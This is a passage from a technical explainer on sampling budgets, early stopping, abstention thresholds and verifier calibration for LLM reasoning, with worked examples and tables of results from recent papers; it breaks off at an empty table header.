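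Overestimating $p$ leads to too few samples, which lowers coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. At $C=0.99$, a predicted $p$ of 0.5 gives 7 samples. If the true $p$ is 0.05, the problem needs 90, and 7 samples include a correct one only 30% of the time. Underestimating $p$ wastes compute but doesn't reduce coverage. A problem with a true $p$ of 0.5 and a predicted $p$ of 0.05 gets 90 samples when 7 would be enough.

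The formula needs the generator's success rate on the problem, which is different from the probability that one particular solution is correct. Even knowing for certain whether one solution is correct is a poor basis for deciding how many to sample. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of predicting the chance of at least one success in $k$ samples on MATH-500 problems, with Qwen3-8B as the generator. Setting $p$ to 1 if one sampled solution was correct and 0 if it was not gave a mean squared error of 0.054 at $k=1$ and 0.154 at $k=64$. A probe trained on success rates, using only the model's internal state after the question, had errors of 0.047 and 0.013.

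### Why calibration alone is not enough

Suppose half of all problems have $p=0.5$ and half have $p=0.05$, and a value model can't tell them apart. It gives every problem the average, 0.275, which is perfectly calibrated. For a 99% success rate, the formula then gives 15 samples. These almost always include a correct solution to an easy problem, but they include one for only 54% of the hard problems, so the overall success rate is 77%.

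The shortfall occurs because $1-(1-p)^N$ is concave in $p$, so repeated sampling solves fewer problems in a mix of easy and hard ones than in a set of equally hard problems with the same average $p$. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

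A model that could distinguish the two kinds of problem would reach the 99% target by assigning them 7 and 90 samples, an average of 48.5. A fixed budget would need 77 samples per problem to reach 99% on average. The saving comes from distinguishing the problems, which the resolution term of the Brier decomposition measures.

When a value model can't distinguish between problems, a lower quantile of $p$ is a safer prediction than the mean. The usual training losses push predictions towards the mean, which is too high for the harder problems. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned a PRM on rollout success rates to predict several quantiles, and used the 10% quantile to set budgets. If that prediction is right, the true success probability is at least as high as the predicted quantile for 90% of problems. In the example, the 10% quantile is 0.05, so every problem gets 90 samples, which meets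 the target but doesn't reduce the number of samples used.

They prove that this method succeeds with probability at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $\tilde\beta$ is at least the chosen quantile level. At $C=0.99$ and a quantile level of 0.1, the guaranteed success probability is at most 89%. The guarantee requires an unlimited budget and a verifier that always picks a correct solution if there is one.

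Noise in the labels can make the quantile too low. Suppose every problem in a group has $p=0.2$, so that 21 samples would be enough. With eight rollouts per label, 17% of the labels are zero by chance, so the 10% quantile of the labels is zero and the system draws the maximum number of samples it allows.

### Adaptive best-of-N with raw and recalibrated scores

Park and colleagues tested the method with six generators and at most 64 samples per problem. They set $C=0.99$ and scored each problem with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before generation. They used the recalibrated scores only to set the number of samples and ranked the finished solutions by the original PRM scores, so the experiment tests the sampling budget separately from the selection of a solution.

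The table shows accuracy on MATH500 in percent. The last column is the average number of samples with recalibrated scores, as a share of 64.

| Generator | One sample | 64 samples | Budget from raw scores | Budget from recalibrated scores | Share of samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 25% |
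| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |

With raw scores, the budget fell to 1.6% of the maximum, or about one sample per problem, and accuracy fell to the single-sample level. The formula assigns one sample only when the score is at least 0.99, so nearly every problem must have scored that high. One likely reason is that this PRM scores steps for correctness, and an empty solution contains no mistakes. The budget was also the same for all six generators, because the PRM can't distinguish between them.

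With recalibrated scores, adaptive sampling kept between 68% and 95% of the accuracy gained from drawing 64 samples for every problem. But best-of-N accuracy often levels off well before 64 samples, so a fixed 15 or 20 samples per problem might also have kept much of the gain.

Results with the Math-Shepherd PRM suggest that some of the benefit of recalibration in the main experiment may come simply from taking more than one sample. Budgets set from this PRM's raw scores averaged about 5.5 samples per problem on MATH500. With these budgets, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 83.5% with budgets set from recalibrated scores and 84.6% with 64 samples. The recalibrated budgets used slightly more compute than the raw ones.

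On AIME, adaptive budgets based on recalibrated scores used 91% to 100% of the maximum number of samples. Raw scores again led to about one sample per problem. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the test had only 60 problems. With R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy was 26.7% with 64 samples per problem and 18.0% with adaptive budgets, which used 96% as many samples. A 4% reduction in sampling is unlikely to explain that drop.

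### Adaptive beam search

The same formula can set the width of a beam search. Park and colleagues tested two ways of narrowing a search that starts out keeping $K=8$ prefixes and generating $M=8$ continuations of each.

One variant adjusts the number of continuations per prefix according to the lowest score among the $K$ prefixes. It calculates $N$ from that score and generates $N/K$ continuations of each prefix, rounded up. If the lowest score is 0.2, the formula gives 21 samples in total, so the variant generates three continuations of each of the eight prefixes.

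The other variant keeps $M$ fixed and changes the number of prefixes. It sorts the prefixes by score and keeps the top $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number for which $kM$ continuations are enough at the $k$th score. Suppose $M = 8$. If the best prefix scores 0.5, it needs only 7 continuations, so the search can drop all the other prefixes. If the best two score 0.3 and 0.28, 8 continuations from one prefix are too few, but 16 from two are enough.

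For the four generators not trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, changing $K$ lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points and used 53% to 90% of the full search's samples. Changing $M$ shifted accuracy by −1.2 to +1.0 points and used 58% to 99% of the samples.

The two R1 generators did better with the narrower searches. R1-Llama-8B rose from 70.2% to 83.2% when $K$ varied and to 85.4% when $M$ varied, using at most 40% of the samples. A narrower search gives the PRM fewer chances to select an overrated prefix, which could explain the improvement, but the experiment doesn't test this. Park and colleagues ran each search only once and pruned only every fifth step to save time.

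The formula's guarantee also assumes that the generator finishes every continuation and that a perfect verifier then chooses among the results. Beam search prunes again before the solutions are finished, so it can still discard the only correct one.

### What a coverage target leaves out

A sample count that gives a high chance of at least one correct solution doesn't give an equally high chance of a correct final answer. The strict verifier from the best-of-N example gives a high score to 62% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. The formula gives 7 samples for a problem with $p=0.5$ and 90 for one with $p=0.05$, and coverage is 99% on both. Best-of-N with this verifier is right 92% of the time on the easier problem and 61% on the harder one, where most of the 90 samples are wrong.

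On MATH, Iyengar found that the accuracy of majority voting over Llama-3-8B samples stayed near 43% while coverage rose to 98%. Extra samples can also lower accuracy. When Park and colleagues selected solutions with another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 75.6% with one sample to 62.8% with 64. Adaptive budgets gave 70.2%, which was better than 64 samples because the poor selector had fewer solutions to choose from.

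The samples may also be dependent. Separate samples from the same prompt are independent given $p$, but continuations of a shared prefix aren't independent attempts at the whole problem. Suppose half of all first steps always lead to a correct solution and the rest never do. Seven separate solutions then include a correct one 99% of the time, while seven continuations of a single first step do so only 50% of the time. Attempts that use feedback from earlier failures aren't independent either.

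The hardest problems use the most compute. With a maximum of 64 samples and $C=0.99$, every problem with a predicted $p$ below about 0.07 gets all 64. If $p$ is 0.001, those 64 samples have only a 6% chance of including a correct solution. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this policy may be too optimistic, and suggest abstaining on such problems or sending them to a stronger model.

### Sharing a fixed total across problems

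When many problems share one budget, the useful quantity is the gain from one more sample. After $k$ samples, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. The next sample raises this by

$$p(1-p)^k,$$

the probability that the first $k$ samples fail and the next succeeds. This gain shrinks with every sample. To maximise the expected number of problems with a correct solution, the system can therefore assign samples one at a time, always to the problem with the largest gain.

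For a given $k$, the gain is largest at $p=1/(k+1)$, so neither the easiest nor the hardest problems have priority in general. Suppose one problem has $p=0.5$ and another has $p=0.05$. The first four samples on the easier problem add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, all more than the 0.05 from a first sample on the harder one. The first four samples should therefore go to the easier problem and the next ten to the harder one.

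*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested Park and colleagues' formula as a rule for dividing samples among problems, with an average budget of 16 samples per problem. The rule used the true success rates, a target of $C=0.95$, and a cap on each problem's samples to stay within the total budget. The table shows the rule's gain in coverage over equal budgets as a share of the largest possible gain.

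| Problems and generator | Average success rate | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

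The formula works well when the budget is large relative to the difficulty. On hard problem sets, it allocates too many samples to problems the generator will probably never solve. Better estimates of $p$ can't correct this, because the formula already used the true values.

In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) had earlier allocated samples by marginal gain, using learned predictions of $p$. On mathematics problems, with budgets of at least eight samples per problem, their method used 25% to 50% less compute to reach the same success rate as giving every problem the same number of samples. A perfect checker selected the answers, so these results measure coverage.

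On programming problems, half of which the generator never solved, the method did worse than giving every problem the same budget when the total budget was large. The cause was small errors in predictions near zero. If the model predicts 1% for an impossible problem, the estimated gain from another sample is still 0.0055 after 60 samples. For a problem with a true success probability of 10%, the gain is only 0.0042 after 30 samples, so the method samples the impossible problem first. An error of one percentage point on an impossible problem adds only 0.0001 to its Brier score, but such errors can redirect a large share of the budget.

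Damani and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping held-out problems into bins by predicted score and assigning one budget to each bin. This put impossible and nearly impossible problems in the same bin. The method beat giving every problem the same budget at every total budget tested.

### Probabilities or only an order

Dividing a sampling budget between problems in advance by marginal gain requires success probabilities, because the same ranking of problems can call for opposite allocations. Suppose two problems share 14 samples. If their success probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the easier problem should get 4 samples and the harder one 10. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.005, the easier problem should get all 14.

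The scores don't have to be success probabilities. If they are comparable across problems, a developer can sort labelled problems into bins by score, measure the success rate in each bin and calculate the budgets from these rates. The value model is then used only to order the problems.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, uses a cruder signal, which is whether two sampled answers to a question agree. Questions whose answers agree get no more samples, and the remaining budget is split evenly among the questions whose answers differ. The derivation assigns a success probability of 1 to questions with matching answers, which is too high, but the even split doesn't depend on the exact values. With majority voting and an average of four samples per question, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than with equal budgets, averaged over five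 models and five benchmarks. At 16 samples, no individual setting showed a significant gain.

With an answer checker, the system can stop working on a problem as soon as it is solved. If the success probabilities are known, another attempt at an unsolved problem adds $p$ to the expected number of solved problems, however many attempts have failed. The system should therefore try the unsolved problem with the highest $p$, so it only needs to know how the problems rank. When $p$ is uncertain, each failure is evidence that the problem is harder than predicted, and the system again needs the estimates themselves, not just their order.

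Bae tested how accurate the order has to be in this setting, using another model's past success rates on the same problems. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, using these rates raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved to 27%, from 14% when taking unsolved problems in turn. Bae then added noise to the rates. The gain was 12.2 points when the noisy rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true rates, 4.2 points at 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42, with a small loss at 0.29. Difficulty ratings that strong language models gave from the problem text alone had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models.

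The checker has to be reliable too. In simulations where it accepted 5% of wrong solutions, the gain on hard problems almost disappeared, because most of the unsolvable problems left the pool with a wrong answer.

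## Stopping early and abstaining

The budgeting methods use a score given before the generator starts to decide how much to sample. A system can also score answers as they arrive, stop once one scores high enough, and abstain if none does. Stopping and abstaining both depend on comparing a score with a threshold. Whether the scores must be calibrated depends mainly on how the developer sets that threshold.

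### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a correct answer is worth +1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and no answer is worth 0. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, returning it has an expected payoff of

$$p-c(1-p)=(1+c)p-c,$$

which is positive exactly when $p>c/(1+c)$. The threshold is 0.5 for $c=1$, 0.75 for $c=3$ and 0.99 for $c=99$.

This rule treats the score as the true probability that the answer is correct. With $c=3$, an answer that scores 0.8 appears to be worth 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2. If its true probability is only 0.6, returning it loses 0.6 on average. An error in the score does no harm if the score and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold, so a score of 0.95 for an answer with a true probability of 0.8 still leads to the right decision.

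Raw confidence can be a poor basis for deciding whether to return an answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 how confident they were in their answers. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, so a system with $c=3$ would have returned them. More reasoning made the models more overconfident on questions they got wrong. Asking a model to look for flaws in its earlier reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

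### Setting the threshold from labelled data

A developer who has labelled answers from the same distribution can choose a threshold without the formula, by trying every threshold on those answers and keeping the one with the highest average payoff. If a value model gives every answer a tenth of its true probability, the best threshold for $c=3$ is near 0.075 instead of 0.75, and the system makes the same decisions as with calibrated scores. A new value of $c$ requires another pass over the data but no new labels.

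Tuning the threshold therefore needs only comparable scores. If the scores aren't comparable, tuning still finds the best single threshold, but the system will reject some answers that are more likely to be right than some it accepts.

Calibration is necessary when the probability itself has to be accurate. A developer who knows the costs but has no labelled answers can only use the formula, which needs an accurate probability. So does a system that tells users how likely an answer is to be wrong, or one that compares its own answer with another system's. Suppose a stronger model is right 90% of the time on such problems and charges a fee of 0.2 per problem, with $c=3$. Its answer is worth 4 × 0.9 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the system's own answer is worth $4p-3$, so the system should pay for the stronger model whenever $p$ is below 0.85.

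### Risk–coverage curves

Coverage is the share of problems that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve unchanged, so the curve measures ranking across problems, not calibration. Unlike the ROC curve, it also depends on how often the generator is right.

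We can use the curve to calculate the average payoff at each threshold. If the system answers a share $C$ of problems with risk $R$, its average payoff per problem is $C\,(1-(1+c)R)$. The table uses calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $c=3$.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Payoff per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.125 |
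| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 0.08 |

The formula's threshold of 0.75 gives the highest payoff, with a selective risk of 12.5%. An answer breaks even at a 25% chance of being wrong, and the selective risk is lower because only the least certain accepted answers are that risky. A developer who lowered the threshold until 25% of returned answers were wrong would do no better than by always abstaining.

### Stopping before the reasoning ends

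Early stopping uses a threshold to decide whether to continue. In a simple version, as in rejection sampling, the system stops once a complete solution scores high enough. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a verifier that reads two solutions together and rates each from 0 to 10. Their system generates more solutions only if the verifier judges both wrong. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used, though that benchmark has only 30 problems.

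Other methods pause the model's reasoning partway through a single solution, ask for a provisional answer, and either return that answer or let the reasoning continue. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give an example in which Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens about a problem whose answer is 109. Its provisional answer was 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384 and 109 from 512 onwards, so about half of the reasoning came after the model had reached its final answer.

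The decision to stop should depend on whether further reasoning is likely to improve the provisional answer, not just on the probability that the answer is already correct. If an answer has a 5% chance of being right now and would still have a 5% chance after thousands more tokens, the system should stop despite the low score. Dong and colleagues therefore trained their stopping rule to predict whether the provisional answer is wrong but full reasoning would get it right.

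*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds so that the system can give up on unsolvable questions. The system returns an answer when confidence passes the upper threshold and gives up when it falls below the lower one, which rises as the model uses more tokens. The lower threshold added little when three-quarters of the questions were solvable. When half or more were unsolvable, many runs with only the upper threshold used their full token budget without reaching it, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

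A learned stopping rule should be compared with cutting off every question after the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues did this for 15 combinations of model and benchmark, using thresholds meant to lose at most 5% of questions. On average, the fixed limit saved 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit on open-ended mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions.

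### Guaranteed error rates

A threshold that meets an error target on labelled data may miss it on new problems, especially if the developer chose it from many candidates. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, choosing thresholds on 50 problems and measuring the risk on the rest. Over 40 random splits, the risk on the remaining problems often exceeded the target when they chose thresholds only because the observed risk was below it. The risk stayed below the target when they added a small-sample correction to the observed risk before choosing.

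Dong and colleagues used another method, called Learn-then-Test, which treats each threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise. If a threshold loses $k$ of $n$ labelled questions and the target risk is $\alpha$, the method calculates

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le k\bigr],$$

the chance of seeing so few losses if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$. A value of at most $\delta$ certifies the threshold. The method tests thresholds in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the most aggressive, and stops at the first failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold it certifies then has a true risk of at most $\alpha$, so the developer can pick the cheapest.

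Even with no losses, the test at $\alpha=\delta=0.05$ needs at least 59 questions, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n\le0.05$. With 200 questions, a threshold can lose at most four (2%) and still pass.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) explains that conformal risk control limits the risk in expectation rather than with high probability. If each question has a loss of 0 or 1, the method accepts a threshold when $(k+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$, where $k$ is the number of losses on $n$ labelled questions. With $\alpha=0.05$ and no losses, 19 questions are enough. The guarantee is weaker because the risk is at most 5% only on average over possible labelled samples, so a particular sample may lead to a threshold with a higher risk.

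None of these methods requires calibrated scores, but they all assume that the labelled questions and the future ones come from the same distribution. Conformal risk control also assumes that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption about the risk. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that early-exit risk violated this assumption for many models and datasets, so it uses Learn-then-Test, which does not require the assumption.

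Better confidence scores can still reduce the number of tokens used by a system with a risk guarantee. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares three ways of training a model, using Learn-then-Test to decide when to stop. All three kept the risk within its limit, but the one with the best-calibrated confidence used the fewest tokens at similar accuracy. Calibration is unlikely to explain the difference, because a strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change calibration without changing which answers pass a tuned threshold. One competing method produced confidence scores in coarse steps, so it couldn't separate answers with the same score. The trained models may also have differed in how they reasoned.

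A guarantee with a 5% target can limit very different error rates. Wang and colleagues limit the share of all questions on which the system stops confidently with a wrong answer. Suppose it stops confidently on 100 of 1,000 questions and 40 of those answers are wrong. That is 4% of all questions, which meets the target, but 40% of the confident answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues limit the share of questions the system gets wrong because it stopped early, so questions that full reasoning would also get wrong don't count. Neither figure measures how likely a returned answer is to be wrong.

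Dong and colleagues chose thresholds on one benchmark and tested them on another with the same model. The average risk was at most 3.6% on the original benchmark. On the new one, it exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs for both the learned rule and the fixed token limit, with worst cases of 45% and 51%. Most failures occurred when the new benchmark needed longer reasoning. Choosing the threshold again with labelled questions from the new benchmark brought the risk below 5% in all 44 pairs.

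In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, the corrected thresholds kept the risk below the target when the questions switched between AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Their method measures a different risk, and its guarantee doesn't cover such a switch, but its correction for a small sample may have left enough margin for it.

### Why winners' scores are too high

Best-of-N also changes the distribution of answers, even on the same problems. The system compares only the selected answer's score with the threshold, and scores that are calibrated over all solutions can be far too high for selected ones. Post-selection calibration is calibration measured only on the answers that a selection rule returned.

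Suppose a collection has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a verifier scores each solution "high" or "low". On easy problems, 90% of solutions score high, and 95% of these are correct. On hard problems, 10% score high, and 30% of these are correct. Across the collection, the probability that a high-scoring solution is correct is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, so a verifier that reports 0.885 for every high-scoring solution is calibrated at that score.

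Now suppose best-of-N selects the solution, breaking ties at random. With 64 solutions, a hard problem has at least one high-scoring solution with probability $1-0.9^{64}=0.999$, so nearly every winner scores high. The table shows how high-scoring winners change as N grows, and its last column gives the average payoff from returning one when $c=3$.

| N | Share from hard problems | Correct | Payoff per answer |
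|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88.5% | +0.54 |
| 4 | 26% | 78.4% | +0.13 |
| 16 | 45% | 65.8% | −0.37 |
| 64 | 50% | 62.5% | −0.50 |

More sampling gives hard problems more chances to produce a high score, so they make up a larger share of the high-scoring winners, even though the individual solutions are no worse than before. A system that still treats a high score as an 88.5% chance of being correct predicts a gain of 0.54 per answer at N = 64 but loses 0.50.

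Random scoring errors also make winners' scores too high, as they do in tree search. *Valuing Winners* (2026) calls the resulting overestimate the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives its size when a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The winner of N is overestimated by

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;m_N$$

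on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, $\lambda$ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. For N = 16, $m_N$ is 1.77. If $\sigma=0.1$ and all solutions are equally good, so that $\lambda=0$, the winner's score is too high by 0.18. At $\lambda=0.75$, it is too high by 0.09.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a related experiment with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages were too large by 5.0 points on average. Shrinking each advantage according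 to the estimated noise brought the average within 0.6 points of the true value.

### Calibration within each problem prevents the error

In both the easy-and-hard example and the noisy scores, the scores aren't calibrated among solutions to a single problem. Suppose they were, meaning that on every problem, a fraction $s$ of the solutions with score $s$ are correct. We draw N independent solutions to one problem. Once we know a solution's score, the other solutions' scores give no further information about whether it is correct. So if the selection rule uses only the scores, a winner with score $s$ is still correct with probability $s$. This is true for every problem, so it is also true for any mixture of problems.

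In the example, high-scoring solutions would then score 0.95 on easy problems and 0.30 on hard ones. With $c=3$, the system would answer the easy problems and abstain on the hard ones, gaining 0.8 on half of the problems, or an average of 0.4 per problem.

This condition is hard to meet because the verifier's scores have to reflect how difficult each problem is for the generator. Meeting it also doesn't ensure good selection, since a verifier that scores every solution with its problem's success rate meets the condition but chooses among them at random. The argument fails if the selection rule uses information beyond the scores, such as how many solutions share an answer.

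Labelling winners directly is a simpler way to get an accurate figure. In the example with N = 64, it would show that high-scoring winners are right 62.5% of the time. But it can't separate easy problems from hard ones, so with $c=3$ the system would abstain on everything.

*Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports both problems in practice. It set thresholds for a guaranteed error rate on unselected solutions, then applied them to best-of-N winners. For a probe on Qwen3-4B, the risk among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target as selection became stronger. With thresholds set on winners chosen in the same way, the guarantee held for every N, but at N = 32 the system accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main settings. The small labelled sets, of 74 and 122 problems, may explain part of the low coverage.

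### The Multi-Sequence Verifier

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* tests selection, post-selection calibration and early stopping together. Most verifiers score each solution separately. The Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV) is a small network that takes as input the generator's internal states at the final answers of all N solutions, along with the share of solutions that agree with each answer. It estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The researchers trained it on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 64 solutions for each of 224 problems.

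With 64 solutions, picking the one with the highest MSV score was right 58.7% of the time on AMC12 competition problems, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. The set has only 134 problems, so the difference is about five problems. On four other benchmarks, the gain was 1 to 2 percentage points. MSV had no consistent advantage with four solutions.

The researchers attribute the better selection to better calibration. Better calibration can't be the direct cause, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores within a problem. In some of their results, the better-calibrated verifier selects worse answers. The table shows the ECE over all solutions and the accuracy of the selected answers. "Probe" is a small classifier that scores one solution at a time, and "MSV, one solution" has the same design as MSV but sees only the solution it is scoring.

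| Test | Verifier | ECE | Accuracy of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 16 solutions | Probe | 0.073 | 73.5% |
| | MSV | 0.113 | 74.7% |
| AIME with Qwen3-1.7B, 64 solutions | MSV, one solution | 0.044 | 45.5% |
| | Probe | 0.063 | 52.2% |
| | MSV | 0.064 | 53.6% |

On AIME, the verifier with the lowest ECE had the lowest selection accuracy, by almost seven points. The ECEs varied a lot between training runs, so their exact order is uncertain, but they clearly don't predict selection accuracy. Much of the study's evidence for better calibration consists of Brier scores, which Murphy's decomposition shows also improve with resolution. More likely, the other solutions give MSV extra information that improves both its probabilities and its selection. Agreement among them helps MSV judge how hard the problem is, which improves the probabilities, and which answer is likely to be right,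 which improves the selection.

Calibration matters when a system uses the winner's score as a confidence estimate. The study found that MSV's scores for its own winners were more reliable than those of verifiers that score one solution at a time. On MATH, the Brier score for winners got steadily worse from N = 4 to N = 64 for the probe and the one-solution MSV, as the winner's curse would predict. Their winners became slightly more accurate over the same range, so a harder mix of answers doesn't explain the worse scores. The Brier scores for the full MSV and a 7-billion-parameter PRM did not worsen steadily.

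For early stopping, the generator writes 64 solutions in parallel. Whenever the word "Wait" appears in one of them, the system prompts the generator for a provisional answer and scores it. All 64 solutions stop as soon as one score reaches the threshold. On MATH, MSV matched the highest accuracy that the one-solution verifiers reached, using less than half as many tokens. It also had the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens on three of the other four benchmarks, all but Omni-MATH.

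Scoring so many provisional answers takes time. On AIME without early stopping, generating the 64 solutions took 132 seconds. Scoring their answers took another 119 seconds with the PRM, 23 with MSV and 0.01 with the probe. The PRM had a better trade-off than the probe when the researchers counted tokens, but a much worse one when they measured time.

These savings don't depend on calibrated probabilities either. The researchers drew the trade-off curves by trying every threshold and suggest choosing one by cross-validation. Both procedures only require scores to be comparable across problems and solution stages.

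The data used to tune the threshold should come from the same stopping procedure, because stopping at the first high score is also a form of selection. On AIME, "Wait" appeared about once every 200 tokens and solutions could run to 4,096 tokens, so 64 solutions could produce more than 1,000 scored answers. If each of 1,000 wrong answers independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, at least one would pass 63% of the time. A threshold that is safe for one finished solution could therefore be far too low for this system.

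## Why a model can rank well and be miscalibrated, or the reverse

As in the derivation of the voting weights, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds that a solution is correct into two parts. One depends on $\pi_x$, the generator's success rate on problem $x$. The other depends on the solution's likelihood ratio $R$, which is how much more often solutions like it occur among correct solutions to $x$ than among incorrect ones:

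$$\text{logit}(p)=\text{logit}(\pi_x)+\log R.$$

All solutions to one problem share the same $\pi_x$, so their order depends only on $\log R$. A model can therefore select well without estimating $\pi_x$. A model that outputs only $\pi_x$ is calibrated, but it is useless for selection because it gives every solution to a problem the same score.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, prove a similar identity for partial solutions. If $V(x)$ is the success probability of a prefix $x$ under a fixed generator, adding the token $a$ changes its log-odds by

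$$\text{logit}\,V(x+a)-\text{logit}\,V(x)=\log\frac{\Pr(a\mid x,\text{success})}{\Pr(a\mid x,\text{failure})}.$$

The problem's difficulty sets the initial log-odds. Each token then raises or lowers them, depending on whether it is more common in successful or failed solutions.

### Pairwise losses leave difficulty undetermined

Developers often train verifiers on pairs made up of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry loss,

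$$-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the raw scores of the two solutions. With unlimited data, the raw scores converge to $\log R+c_x$, where $c_x$ is an unknown constant for problem $x$ that cancels in the difference and so doesn't affect the loss. They would be log-odds only if $c_x$ equalled $\text{logit}(\pi_x)$, and nothing in the loss favours that value. In practice, $c_x$ depends on the network's initial weights and on how training on other problems happens to affect this one.

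Suppose two solutions to different problems both have $R=9$. If the generator solves the first problem half the time and the second 5% of the time, the first solution has a 0.90 probability of being correct and the second has a 0.32 probability. A verifier trained on pairs could score them equally, or score the one less likely to be correct higher, and still order the solutions to each problem perfectly.

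With this fault, AUROC is much higher for pairs from the same problem than for pairs from different problems. Separate reliability diagrams for easy and hard problems would also show similarly shaped curves, shifted sideways from each other. The shift can be largest on the hardest problems, because a problem that the generator never solves yields no training pairs.

### Cross-entropy can fall through difficulty alone

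With enough data and capacity, a model trained with cross-entropy would learn both terms, but they can contribute very unequally to the loss. If a model scores every solution to a problem with the success rate $\pi$, its average loss on that problem is

$$h(\pi)=-\pi\log\pi-(1-\pi)\log(1-\pi).$$

In the earlier collection, where the success rates are 95% and 5%, a constant score of 0.5 has a loss of $\log 2=0.693$. Learning only which problems are easy lowers the loss to $h(0.05)=0.199$, and this drop is 71% of the possible reduction. Perfect judgement of individual solutions could remove only the remaining 0.199. If the success rates were 60% and 40%, difficulty would account for 3% of the possible reduction, and the rest would have to come from telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

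The sign of this during training is a loss that falls while within-problem AUROC stays near 0.5 and best-of-N accuracy hardly improves.

A developer can prevent this by keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each training problem. The success rate in the training data is then 50% on every problem, so knowing a problem's difficulty no longer lowers the loss. The best possible score becomes $R/(1+R)$, the same as under a pairwise loss with $c_x=0$. The model has to learn to rank solutions within each problem, but its scores are calibrated only for problems that the generator solves half the time.

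### A test of a ranking loss

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) compares several losses for training PRMs on Math-Shepherd's labels. Its ranking loss compares the steps within one solution. It pushes each correct step's score above the scores of earlier correct steps, and above the scores of all incorrect steps by a margin $\zeta$. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 when each verifier selects from 128 solutions.

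| Training loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
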